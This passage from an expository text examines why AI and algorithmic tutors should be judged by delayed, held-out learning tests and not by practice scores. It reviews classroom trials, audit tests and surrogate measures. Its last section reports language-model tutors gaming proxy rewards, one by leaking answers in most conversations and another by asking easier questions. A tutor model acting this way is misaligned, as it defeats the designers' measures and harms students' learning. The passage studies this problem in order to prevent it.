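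These experiments also complicate the design of a held-out measure. Taking a test is good practice, so a student who takes one on the last day of the course will probably do better on the same material three months later. Designers can avoid this by giving the immediate and delayed tests to different students, or by testing different concepts each time.

Help during practice can have a similar effect to rereading. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which people learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards, but the unguided group did better six weeks later.

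Asking students how much they have learned doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to judge by performance too. In one survey, 93% of undergraduates wrongly favoured studying in one block over spreading it out.

Practice performance is an unreliable guide to learning, but that does not make low scores a good sign, because students also make mistakes when the exercises are too hard or the explanations are poor. A tutor rewarded for students' wrong answers would be worse than one rewarded for their right answers.

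### A surprise test in a physics course

Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, used a test with most of the features that a held-out measure needs. They compared homework in *blocked* order, with three problems in a row on each topic, to homework in *interleaved* order, which changed topic with every problem and returned to earlier topics in later assignments.

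The course had 350 students in two lecture groups. Each group had one kind of homework for four weeks and then the other kind for four more. Within each stage, both groups solved the same 84 problems, so only the order differed.

The students took a surprise test at the end of each stage, so they could not cram for it. The test had three new problems, all harder than the homework, on topics they had last seen more than a week before. Two of the problems combined separate topics. For example, students had to use both Faraday's law and the formula for torque on a current loop to analyse a loop inside an MRI machine. Neither the homework nor the classes had covered this combination.

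| | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, first stage | 74% | 69% |
| Surprise test, first stage | 43% | 54% |
| Homework, second stage | 76% | 67% |
| Surprise test, second stage | 27% | 47% |

A system rewarded for homework scores would have chosen blocked problems both times. The students would probably have agreed with that choice, since they rated interleaved homework as harder and thought they learned less from it.

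Completely correct answers were rare, averaging no more than 34% in any condition, so Samani and Pan also scored whether students recalled the formulas they needed. This score showed a larger difference between the two kinds of homework. On a hard test, partial credit can reveal differences that a count of completely correct answers would mostly miss.

The test's three problems could cover only a few of the topics in each stage. Interleaving also spread each topic over several assignments, so students with interleaved homework may have practised the tested topics more recently, which would account for part of their advantage.

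The size of the benefit may not carry over to other courses either. An earlier trial in 54 mathematics classrooms found a gain of 0.83 standard deviations from interleaving. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports a much smaller preliminary gain from a larger study still in progress. Among 813 pupils in 51 classes, the gain was 0.18 standard deviations, with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Those pupils took the test four weeks after their last assignment, but its items had the same structure as the practice problems. It therefore measured retention and the use of a method on new examples, but not transfer to unfamiliar problems.

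### AI tutors in a mathematics class

Practice scores and later scores can also diverge when the tutor is a language model. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an interface similar to ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources, such as the textbook.

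During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The researchers then tested all three groups without the AI. The GPT Base students' grades were 17% lower than the control group's. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, and its students scored about the same as the control group.

Practice grades were higher with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, and so were scores on the later unaided test. But practice grades were also higher with GPT Base than with no AI, even though students who had used GPT Base did worse on the test than those who had no AI. Practice grades also suggested a large benefit from GPT Tutor, while the test showed little or none. A proxy can therefore be useful for choosing between two versions of a tutor and still be a poor guide to whether students should use either.

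Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using GPT Base as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most of these students simply asked for the answer, and GPT Base gave the correct one only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had both hints and input from teachers, so comparing the two tutors shows that the combined safeguards worked, but not how much each contributed.

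### A higher bar for mastery

Designers who distrust practice scores might set a stricter standard for mastery, such as three correct answers in a row on a topic instead of two. Two studies of ALEKS, a program for learning mathematics and science, tested almost exactly this change.

A student working on an ALEKS topic starts with a score of 0. A correct answer adds 1 point, or 2 if it immediately follows another correct answer, and a wrong answer usually subtracts 1. The low threshold for mastery is 3 points and the high threshold is 5. A student can therefore reach the low threshold in as few as two answers and the high threshold in as few as three, if all are correct.

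ALEKS normally applies the high threshold to topics that a student probably doesn't know, according to an initial assessment. These topics also tend to be harder, so a simple comparison of the thresholds would be misleading. Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun (2022), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, compared only topics whose estimated probability of being known was just above or below the cutoff for assigning thresholds. In the first week after learning, students remembered topics learned under the high threshold about 3 percentage points more often. After several weeks, the difference had largely disappeared.

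Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues followed this with an experiment, reported in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. From April 2023, ALEKS randomly assigned the high threshold to 5% of the topics students started and the low threshold to another 5%. To measure retention, the program chose one previously learned topic at random and added a question about it to a regular assessment. The answer didn't affect the student's result. This is a good held-out measure because the tutor's algorithm doesn't influence which topics are tested.

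In data from 1.4 million answers by about 806,000 students, the advantage of the high threshold started at just under 3 points. After six weeks, it was between 1 and 2 points, compared with an overall retention rate of around 60%. Unlike in the earlier study, it seemed to level off above zero. The high threshold probably has a lasting benefit, but a designer who tested students only in the first week would overestimate it by about a factor of two.

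The high threshold also took more time. Students spent an average of 6.6 minutes on each topic, compared with 5.1 minutes under the low threshold, and mastered 78.9% of topics instead of 80.9%. For 100 topics, that is an extra two and a half hours. If students later remember 61.5% of the topics they mastered under the high threshold and 60% under the low one, they end up with about 49 topics either way:

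$$78.9 \times 0.615 \approx 80.9 \times 0.600 \approx 48.5$$

This calculation makes the high threshold look somewhat worse than it is, because it treats topics that students didn't master as completely unknown. Some students who fell short of 5 points would have reached 3. Still, the lasting benefit is small for the time it takes, which students could spend learning new topics or reviewing old ones.

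The effect also varied with a student's first answer on a topic. When that answer was wrong, the high threshold initially raised retention by more than 4 points, although this advantage also shrank. When it was right, the difference stayed below 2 points. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest requiring less practice from students who start with a correct answer.

Earlier research on *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after mastery, fits this pattern. The psychologist Doug Rohrer recommends studying until mastery but calls further study immediately afterwards an inefficient use of time. Soderstrom and Bjork are more positive, citing an experiment in which overlearning improved recall of words up to 28 days later. A review that Matayoshi and colleagues cite estimated that the benefit for cognitive tasks disappears after about 38 days. These findings are compatible, and they show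 why the delay before a test should come from the goal statement, because a test after four weeks could favour a method that has no advantage after three months.

### Tests close to the course and tests further away

How much a tutoring system appears to help can depend heavily on the test used. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) combined the results of 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching. The average gain was 0.73 on tests made locally by researchers or teachers, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. On standardised tests it was 0.13, enough to reach about the 55th.

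One explanation is that the tutors taught too narrowly. Local tests often resemble a tutor's exercises, so students can do well on them by repeating familiar procedures. When a standardised test presents the same concepts in another form, those procedures may no longer help.

Another explanation is that standardised tests cover a lot of material that the tutors never taught. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.73 standard deviations on the topics it teaches and has no effect on other topics. If the topics it teaches make up about 18% of a standardised test, the gain on the whole test will be about 0.13 standard deviations, even though students can use everything they learned. This explanation is plausible for a tutor that covers a few weeks of a year-long course, but much less plausible for one that replaces the whole course.

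The evaluations with standardised tests may also have differed in other ways, such as how many students they included, how long they ran or how closely researchers supervised the classes. Comparing averages between two sets of studies can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers need to give both kinds of test to the same students and sort the questions by whether the tutor taught the topic.

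Not every review finds a large gap between kinds of test. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of more recent tools, found no statistically significant difference between measurement tools. This is only weak evidence against a gap, because a comparison between groups of studies can easily miss a real difference when the groups are small or varied.

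### Audit tests in schools

Schools faced a version of this problem long before AI tutors. When officials judge schools by a test, scores often rise faster than pupils' knowledge of the subject, which researchers call *score inflation*. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, checks for it with an *audit test*, a second test of the same subject that has no consequences for the school. If pupils have learned more of the subject, their scores should rise on both tests.

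In 1991, Koretz and colleagues described a large school district that had used one commercial mathematics test for years and then replaced it with a competitor's. In the first year of the new test, the average third-grade score fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years it climbed back to roughly its old level, which looked like a substantial improvement in teaching.

The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes. The pupils scored about half a school year below the level the district had reached when that test was in official use. Their scores were similar to pupils' scores on the new test in its first year. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the test in official use at the time.

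Teachers can cause score inflation without cheating. They may spend more time on topics that appear in the test and less on those that don't, or coach pupils on details such as the usual wording of a question. A tutoring system trained on a fixed set of exercises can do the same things more thoroughly, because it gets a reward for every answer and has no other information about what the subject includes.

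An audit can also mislead. If the second test emphasises different topics, good teaching may raise its scores less. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz's method therefore compares changes over time rather than raw scores. If pupils make the same reduced effort every year, each year's scores will be too low, but the change between years will be about right.

### Interpreting a small gain on the audit

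Suppose the designers of the German app run an experiment in which 200 students use the new tutor and 200 use the old one. The new tutor's students score 0.40 standard deviations higher than the old tutor's students on the items that the tutor trained with, and 0.05 higher on the audit test.

With $n$ students per group, the standard error of each difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{200}} = 0.10.$$

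The 95% confidence intervals are therefore about 0.20 to 0.60 for the trained items and −0.15 to 0.25 for the audit. (How to choose the number of students is a matter of trial design.)

To find out whether the two gains differ, the designers shouldn't just look at whether those intervals overlap, because the same students took both tests. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the gap is

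$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2 - 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.10^2} = 0.089.$$

The gap is 0.35, with an interval of about 0.17 to 0.53, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The designers can conclude that the new tutor improved performance on the trained items and that this gain is much larger than the gain on the audit. They shouldn't advertise a 0.40 improvement in German. But the audit result is compatible with a gain of 0.20, which would be worth having, as well as with a small loss, so they can't conclude that students learned nothing they could use elsewhere.

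Nor does the gap prove that the tutor was hacking its reward. The audit might simply be a less reliable test. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students rather than from luck. Random error makes scores more spread out, which shrinks a gain measured in standard deviations by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.9 for the trained items and 0.5 for the audit, an equal improvement on both would appear as 0.40 on the first and

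$$0.40 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.9}} = 0.30$$

on the second. Poor reliability could therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

Coverage could explain more. If only a quarter of the audit items involve concepts the tutor taught, a full gain of 0.40 on those items would raise the overall score by about 0.10, which is close to the observed 0.05.

The designers can check this by scoring items on concepts the tutor taught separately from the rest. If the gain is about 0.35 on the taught concepts and zero on the others, the tutor taught its material well, but the course leaves things out. If the goal statement includes the missing concepts, the designers should add them to the course and the reward. Otherwise, they chose an unsuitable audit.

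If the gain is close to zero even on concepts the tutor taught, narrow teaching is the more likely explanation. Designers can then read the lesson records for causes such as repeated sentences or constant hints. Each part of the audit has fewer items than the whole, so its result will be less certain. Designers who expect to need this comparison should write enough items on both taught and untaught concepts from the start.

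### How an audit test wears out

An audit test is useful because nobody has selected the tutor for doing well on it. Once designers use the results to choose between tutors, the test becomes another proxy.

Suppose the German course should prepare students for 200 tasks, and the audit tests 20 of them. Tutor A raises scores by 10 points on those 20 tasks and has no effect on the other 180. Tutor B raises scores by 4 points on all 200.

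| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the audit | 10 | 4 |
| Gain on all 200 tasks | 1 | 4 |
| Expected gain on a new random sample of 20 tasks | 1 | 4 |

Designers who choose by the audit will pick tutor A, which teaches a quarter as much. If they compare only two or three tutors, they are unlikely to find one that matches the audit so closely by accident. But if they compare hundreds, or keep adjusting one tutor after each result, they will tend to end up with one more like A. Random error makes this worse, because luck probably also raised the highest score.

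This can happen even if no one shows the tutor the audit items. If designers see a low score on the dative and increase its weight in the reward, students may learn the dative better, which is a real improvement. But a low score is sometimes partly due to chance, and the designers gave the dative extra attention because it was in the audit's sample. The same audit will therefore tend to overestimate how well the revised tutor teaches concepts outside the sample.

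A large pool of items slows this down. Designers can use one random sample while developing the tutor and keep another sealed until the final decision. If they revise the tutor after a disappointing result on the sealed sample, they need a new one for the next decision. Developers of coding models have a similar reason to keep some software tests hidden. ALEKS draws its retention question from a random topic that the student has already mastered, so there is no short, fixed list of questions for the program to favour.

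Drawing new samples doesn't correct a flaw shared by every task in the pool. If all 200 tasks test only reading and writing, a tutor that never teaches students to understand spoken German can pass every audit, however often the designers replace the items. The designers need to occasionally compare the pool with the goal statement and use a different kind of test, such as a conversation with a German speaker.

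## Running randomised trials with students

If the students of a new German tutor do badly on a held-out test, the tutor may have taught them badly, or they may have been weaker from the start. A randomised trial separates these explanations by assigning each student to a tutor at random, so that on average the groups differ only in their tutor.

### Designing a trial that can show divergence

Designers can test what a reward does by randomising which reward a student's tutor is trained on. Suppose one group of students gets a tutor trained on correct answers, a second gets a tutor trained on delayed recall, and a third gets a simple rule for spaced review. All three groups use the same exercises, hints and screens. If the first group gives the most correct answers during lessons but scores lowest three months later, designers can attribute the low scores to the reward. They couldn't draw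 that conclusion by comparing the first tutor with a printed textbook, because a textbook also lacks hints, instant marking and other features.

Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, came close to such a trial. They worked with CK-12, a non-profit with free online science courses, whose system offers a hint or other help after a wrong answer. From old records, they estimated how policies trained on different rewards would do on 178 biology questions. Rewarding correct second attempts gave 67.2% correct second attempts and an estimated student ability of 0.250 at the end of the session, while rewarding ability gave 60.6% and 0.332. In the live test, they compared only one learned policy, trained on a mixture of the two rewards, with help chosen at random. The learned policy did better on both measures across 166,000 sessions,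 but both measures came from the practice session itself.

Designers also need to record both the proxy and the held-out measure for the same students in every group, which is easy if all groups use the same app but impossible if one group never opens it. The comparison group should get the best method that teachers would otherwise use, because showing that the new tutor beats a random order shows that order matters, but not that anyone should adopt the tutor.

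Before the trial starts, the designers should publish the main outcome, when it will be measured, the subgroups they will examine and the rule for deciding which students count. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, needed such a rule because they studied remedial mathematics sessions that students leave once their scores improve. Counting only students who were still attending would have removed a good programme's most successful students from the analysis. When the researchers tried this restriction, the treated students' starting scores were 0.088 standard deviations below the control students', compared with 0.044 in the full sample. They therefore kept everyone who had ever entered, as long as test scores were available.

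### How many students a trial needs

For two equal groups, the number of students per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from the *power*, the probability that the trial detects an effect of size $d$ if there is one, here 80%. With $d = 0.1$, each group needs about 1,570 students.

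That assumes the designers can randomise students one by one. If a teacher has to run the lesson differently, they must randomise whole classes, and classmates' scores resemble each other because they share a teacher and a timetable. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, the required number grows by a factor of

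$$1 + (25 - 1) \times 0.15 = 4.6,$$

to about 7,200 students per group, or 289 classes. An app that can assign each student separately therefore has a large advantage.

Adjusting for a pre-test reduces the number of students a trial needs. If pre-test and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment leaves 51% of the variance in final scores, so about 800 individually randomised students per group are enough. In a trial that randomises whole classes, the reduction depends on how well the pre-test predicts differences between classes.

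A small trial with no significant effect on the held-out measure doesn't show that a reward is harmless. Ruling out a loss takes as many students as detecting a gain of the same size. If the true effect is zero, designers need 1,570 students per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects on beginners and on advanced students, with equal numbers of each, takes four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of that size, or about 6,300 in each trial group. Few trials have that many students, so their subgroup results are usually better treated as warnings than as conclusions.

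### Trials of learned teaching policies

A review published in 2019 collected the experiments that had compared learned teaching policies with other ways of ordering instruction. More than half favoured the learned policy, but success depended heavily on the subject matter. In paired-associate learning, where students connect two things such as a word and its translation, 11 of 14 studies favoured the learned policy. Where topics built on one another, every study found either mixed results or no significant difference.

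This is discouraging for anyone who wants broad mastery, since most subjects consist of topics that build on one another. The review suggested several reasons. Psychologists have good models of how people memorise pairs, but no comparable theory of how to order related topics. Most studies of related topics taught basic school mathematics, which the pupils were probably also learning in class, so the policy controlled only part of their teaching.

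Studies with favourable results also tended to use easier comparisons. Of the 24 studies with a positive result (including some where only certain students benefited), 17 (71%) compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to be good. Of the remaining studies, 35% did so.

The flashcard trial by Lindsey et al. (2014) was one of those with a stronger comparison, because it tested personalised review against a sensible fixed schedule as well as massed study. Personalised review beat both. Each student used all three schedules, for different parts of the vocabulary, so the researchers could compare each student's results across schedules. This is efficient, but it works only if researchers can measure the outcome separately for each schedule. They couldn't do that with a letter in German, because a student writing one uses everything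 she knows.

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen et al., 2020) tested a scheduling policy with more than 1,000 learners in an online course. Learners with the policy improved their test scores over the course more than those who followed a fixed order, and with fewer activities. They improved about as much as learners who chose their own activities, but with fewer activities and fewer dropouts. The policy's reward also combined learning gains with a preference for fewer activities, so the trial shows that the policy achieved its aim but isn't an independent check of that aim.

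The largest trial of optimised review scheduling had the weakest outcome measure. In *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember more*, Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 50,700 users of a German app for the written driving test. One group got questions from an algorithm related to MEMORIZE, which selects a question with a probability proportional to the chance that the learner has forgotten it. The others got questions at random or in the app's existing order, which put easier questions first. The median forgetting rate was 40% lower with the new method than with the existing order, and 48% lower than with random questions. Upadhyay and colleagues describe these differences as remembering 67% and 92% longer.

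Those figures depend on how they calculated a forgetting rate. They used a single answer and the time since the previous review:

$$\hat{n} = \frac{-\ln \hat{m}}{\text{days since last review}}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is 0.99 after a correct answer and 0.01 after a wrong one. A correct answer after two days gives a rate of 0.005, and a correct answer after four days gives 0.0025. If most answers are correct, a schedule can therefore halve the median rate by doubling the gap before the last review, even if the learners' memories are no better. The researchers compared learners with the same number of reviews over about the same period, but their final gaps could still differ. Answering correctly after a longer gap is some evidence of a stronger memory, but it is not enough to support the claim of "67% longer". Results from the real driving test would have been a better outcome measure.

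The analysis also left out anyone who had used the app for less than two days, on the grounds that no schedule helps people who cram. This removed 78% of the remaining learners with the new method and 73% to 74% of the others. The new software had numerical errors at first, which may have driven some people away. The remaining groups may therefore no longer have been alike.

The size of the gain in engagement depends on the baseline. Learners with the new method were 50.6% more likely to return after four to seven days than learners with random questions. But the app's existing question order had already achieved a 46.7% increase over random questions, so the new method added very little.

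A more recent trial has a better outcome measure. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made an effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a learned policy chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's progress, which was estimated from her attempts and chatbot conversations. The students with the learned policy scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices.

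The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, so a designer using completed problems as a proxy would have missed the benefit. The students with the learned policy spent more time on the platform, and in a statistical analysis this extra time accounted for nearly all of the gain. But nobody randomised the time, so motivation may explain part of that link, if more motivated students both spent longer and learned more.

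Beginners gained 0.215 on average, compared with 0.008 for students who already knew some Python. Chance could easily produce this gap of 0.21, because the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14. The paper also equates the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling, a conversion that Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate".

### AI tutors in schools

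In 2026, researchers also published larger trials of tutors based on language models. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Over eight weeks, half the classes in each school and grade used Google's Gemini for half of their lessons. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher led the lesson. The other classes continued as usual. In the Gemini classes, 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours of use.

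An outside organisation wrote and scored the final test. Half the questions covered material taught during the trial, and half covered broader or earlier material. The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

The interval is wide because there were only 48 classes. With a standard error of 0.115, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.32 or more. If the true effect were 0.258, a trial like this would detect it about 60% of the time. Significant results from trials with low power tend to overstate the effect, so the true gain may well be smaller. To detect an effect of 0.1 reliably, a trial with the same design would need about 500 classes.

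The result also shows why researchers should choose their analysis in advance, as Google & Fab AI did. Without an adjustment for starting scores, the estimate was 0.216 and not statistically significant. The adjustment made it larger and more precise, because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind. Both analyses are defensible, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion.

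The effect varied widely among students. Students who started one standard deviation higher gained 0.195 more. The estimated effect was about +0.35 in grade 8 but −0.08 in grade 7. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, so this is weak evidence of harm, but a good reason to look at younger students again. The researchers had also planned to report five areas of mathematics separately, which might have shown whether the gain was broad, but they dropped this analysis because the test had too few questions in each area.

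Oreopoulos and Low ran a trial over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomising 53 groups, each a single grade in one school. The treated grades spent their remedial sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software. Treated students practised for about 30 minutes a week, and their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

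Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of this gain to practice, because the students hardly used the tutor. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy without the AI tutor has produced similar gains per hour. The test used to measure the gain was also partly tied to the platform, which used students' earlier scores on it to choose their exercises. The researchers plan to add results from the state's annual test, which has no such link.

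Neither of these trials establishes how a change in a proxy relates to a change in learning. In Sierra Leone, students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test scores. In Tennessee, each additional skill that a treated student mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 standard deviations higher. But the control grades didn't use the platform, so this association comes only from treated students, and those who master more skills may also be more diligent.

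A third trial comes much closer. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomised more than 6,000 middle-school students individually, also in Tennessee. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while others could move on after one attempt. The researchers separately randomised whether each student had an AI tutor and which of two sets of topics the student practised. A week later, everyone took a short test on both sets.

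On the first exercise, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. Students attempted 4.62 more questions on average and got 1.23 more right. A designer who had rewarded three correct answers in a row would have seen a large gain in that measure, even though the rule alone did not clearly improve test scores a week later.

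The extra practice may still have helped. Because topics were chosen at random, the trial also showed how much any practice improved later test scores. Practice on the first exercise raised them by only about three percentage points. A single session had so little effect that any additional benefit from the rule would have been hard to detect. Designers can run the same check in their own trials by including a group that doesn't study the tested material. If that group scores about the same as the rest, designers can't learn much from the test about two versions of a tutor.

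Among students who had to meet the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor raised later scores on the first exercise by about another three points, a marginally significant gain. It made no difference on the same exercise for topics they hadn't practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice. Students with the tutor completed fewer questions during the session, so a reward based on the number of questions completed would have penalised the tutor.

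### Using past trials to validate a short-term measure

Designers can't wait three months before every decision. If past trials recorded both a short-term measure and the later outcome, designers can check whether the measure is a good stand-in for the outcome. Statisticians call such a stand-in a *surrogate*.

Correlation is not enough. Suppose that practice scores and exam scores, both out of 100, come from an invented trial:

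| Group | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 60 | 50 |
| Tutor | 80 | 45 |

Within each group, students who score 10 points higher in practice score 5 points higher in the exam on average. If both scores have a standard deviation of 15 within each group, their correlation is 0.5 in each group and still about 0.32 across all students. A designer who looked only at the textbook group would expect the tutor's 20 extra practice points to bring 10 extra exam points, but students with the tutor score 5 points lower in the exam than the textbook group.

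Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and patients have died because of it. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. But a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Besides predicting the outcome, a surrogate must carry the whole effect of the treatment on it:

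$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Here $Y$ is the later outcome, $S$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the group. In words, once we know a student's practice score, knowing her group should not improve our prediction of her exam score. In the example, students who used the tutor score 15 points lower in the exam than textbook students with the same practice score, so practice scores fail the *Prentice criterion*.

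The test can mislead, because students with equal practice scores in different groups may not be alike. Someone who scores 80 with a tutor that raises everyone's score was probably weaker to begin with than someone who scores 80 with a textbook. The weaker student may therefore do worse in the exam, even if the practice score reflects everything the tutor did. A pre-test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

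Few single measures can carry the whole effect, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. Designers use older data to predict the later outcome from all the short-term measures, then estimate the new tutor's effect on that prediction. For example, older data might give

$$\text{predicted exam score} = 10 + 0.05 \times \text{practice score} + 0.7 \times \text{unaided score after a week}.$$

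If a new tutor raises practice scores by 20 points and lowers the unaided score by 4, the predicted change is $1 - 2.8 = -1.8$ points. Athey and colleagues showed that researchers running a job-training trial in California could have used this method to estimate the nine-year effect on employment after only a year and a half.

The index still requires that the whole effect on the outcome come through the short-term measures, and that these measures predict the outcome in the new trial as they did in the older data. If the new tutor gives more hints than the old one, a practice score of 80 no longer predicts the same outcome, and the index will be wrong.

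A more direct approach is to compare effects across trials. For each past trial, designers calculate the effect on the short-term measure and the effect on the later outcome, then check whether one predicts the other. Several comparisons in tutoring and teaching have both:

| Change | Effect in practice | Effect on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson: words chosen with a student model instead of at random | Fewer correct answers | 79% instead of 38% |
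| Samani and Pan: interleaved homework, second stage | −9 points | +20 points |
| Bastani and colleagues: GPT Base instead of no AI | +48% | −17% |
| Bastani and colleagues: GPT Tutor instead of no AI | +127% | About zero |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues: three-in-a-row rule | +28.7 points | No clear change |

None of the five trials showed both a gain in practice and a clear gain later, and in three the two effects had opposite signs. These trials are not a fair sample, because researchers tend to publish and discuss surprising reversals. They are enough to show that practice performance is not, in general, a safe stand-in for learning, but a designer would need a full set of trials, including those with unsurprising results, to estimate how often it fails.

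Even a full set of trials can make a surrogate look better than it is. Chance sometimes puts stronger students in one group, which raises that group's practice and later test scores. Across small trials, the two estimated effects will then be correlated even if the true effects are unrelated. Designers can avoid this by randomly splitting the students in each trial and using one half to estimate the effect on practice and the other half to estimate the effect on the later test.

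Past trials can also validate a surrogate only for the kinds of change they tested. Suppose that in twenty trials of different review schedules, recall after a week reliably predicted recall after three months. That would be good evidence for using one-week recall to evaluate another schedule, but not to evaluate a tutor that can also tell students which words will be on the one-week test.

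## Testing language models trained on proxy rewards

A tutor built from a language model teaches in conversation. It writes whole messages instead of choosing flashcards, so it has many more ways to make the student's next answer correct, the simplest of which is to tell her what to write.

### Tutors that give away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as a tutor for mathematics problems. Another language model played the student instead of a human. The problems were ones that the student model solved in 1% to 60% of attempts without help. After each conversation, the student model tried the same problem several more times with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, $s$.

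A tutor can get full marks under this reward by stating the answer, because the student can copy it. The researchers therefore had a language model check each conversation for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching, and subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ if any check failed:

$$r = s - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{any check fails}]$$

They tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a different model to judge leaks.

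| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor with no penalty produced the largest gain and gave away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. A separate model that scores teaching quality, which the researchers did not use in training, rated this tutor below the untrained one. Leaks did not fall steadily as the penalty rose, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

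The penalty $\lambda$ needed to discourage telling the answer depends on the problem and the judge. If telling always leads to a correct attempt and the judge always notices, telling earns $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, telling earns 0.5, which is less than guidance earns if it gets the student to 60%, but more than it earns on a harder problem where it gets her to 30%. If the judge misses a quarter of leaks, telling earns 0.625 on average, more than guidance earns on either problem. A very large penalty would solve this, but it could make a tutor too reluctant to help. Google's LearnLM 2.0, a model specialised for tutoring, leaked in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points.

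Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded single messages instead of whole conversations. Each message's score was the average of a student model's predicted probability that the student's next reply would be correct and a rating of the message's teaching quality by the language model GPT-4o. The rating criteria included withholding the final answer. The trained tutor's messages had a predicted 0.65 chance of getting a correct reply, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's messages and 0.45 for human tutors'. The trained tutor's quality rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

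This tutor rarely gave the answer, but it made correct replies more likely by asking easier questions. In one conversation about the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o told the student to recalculate the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and most of the tutor's questions were harder than that one. But a reward for a correct next reply is the same whether the step teaches something or is merely easy.

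The 0.65 also came from the student model that had supplied the reward, so it isn't an independent result. No learners used the tutor, but two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. On average they ranked the trained tutor's messages highest, though their rankings barely agreed with each other (Kendall's tau was 0.06) or with the student model's (0.08).

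### A better test that still allowed leaks

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed how the reward measures learning. After the conversation, their student model attempts a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. The tutor's messages are hidden, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The reward is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

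$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

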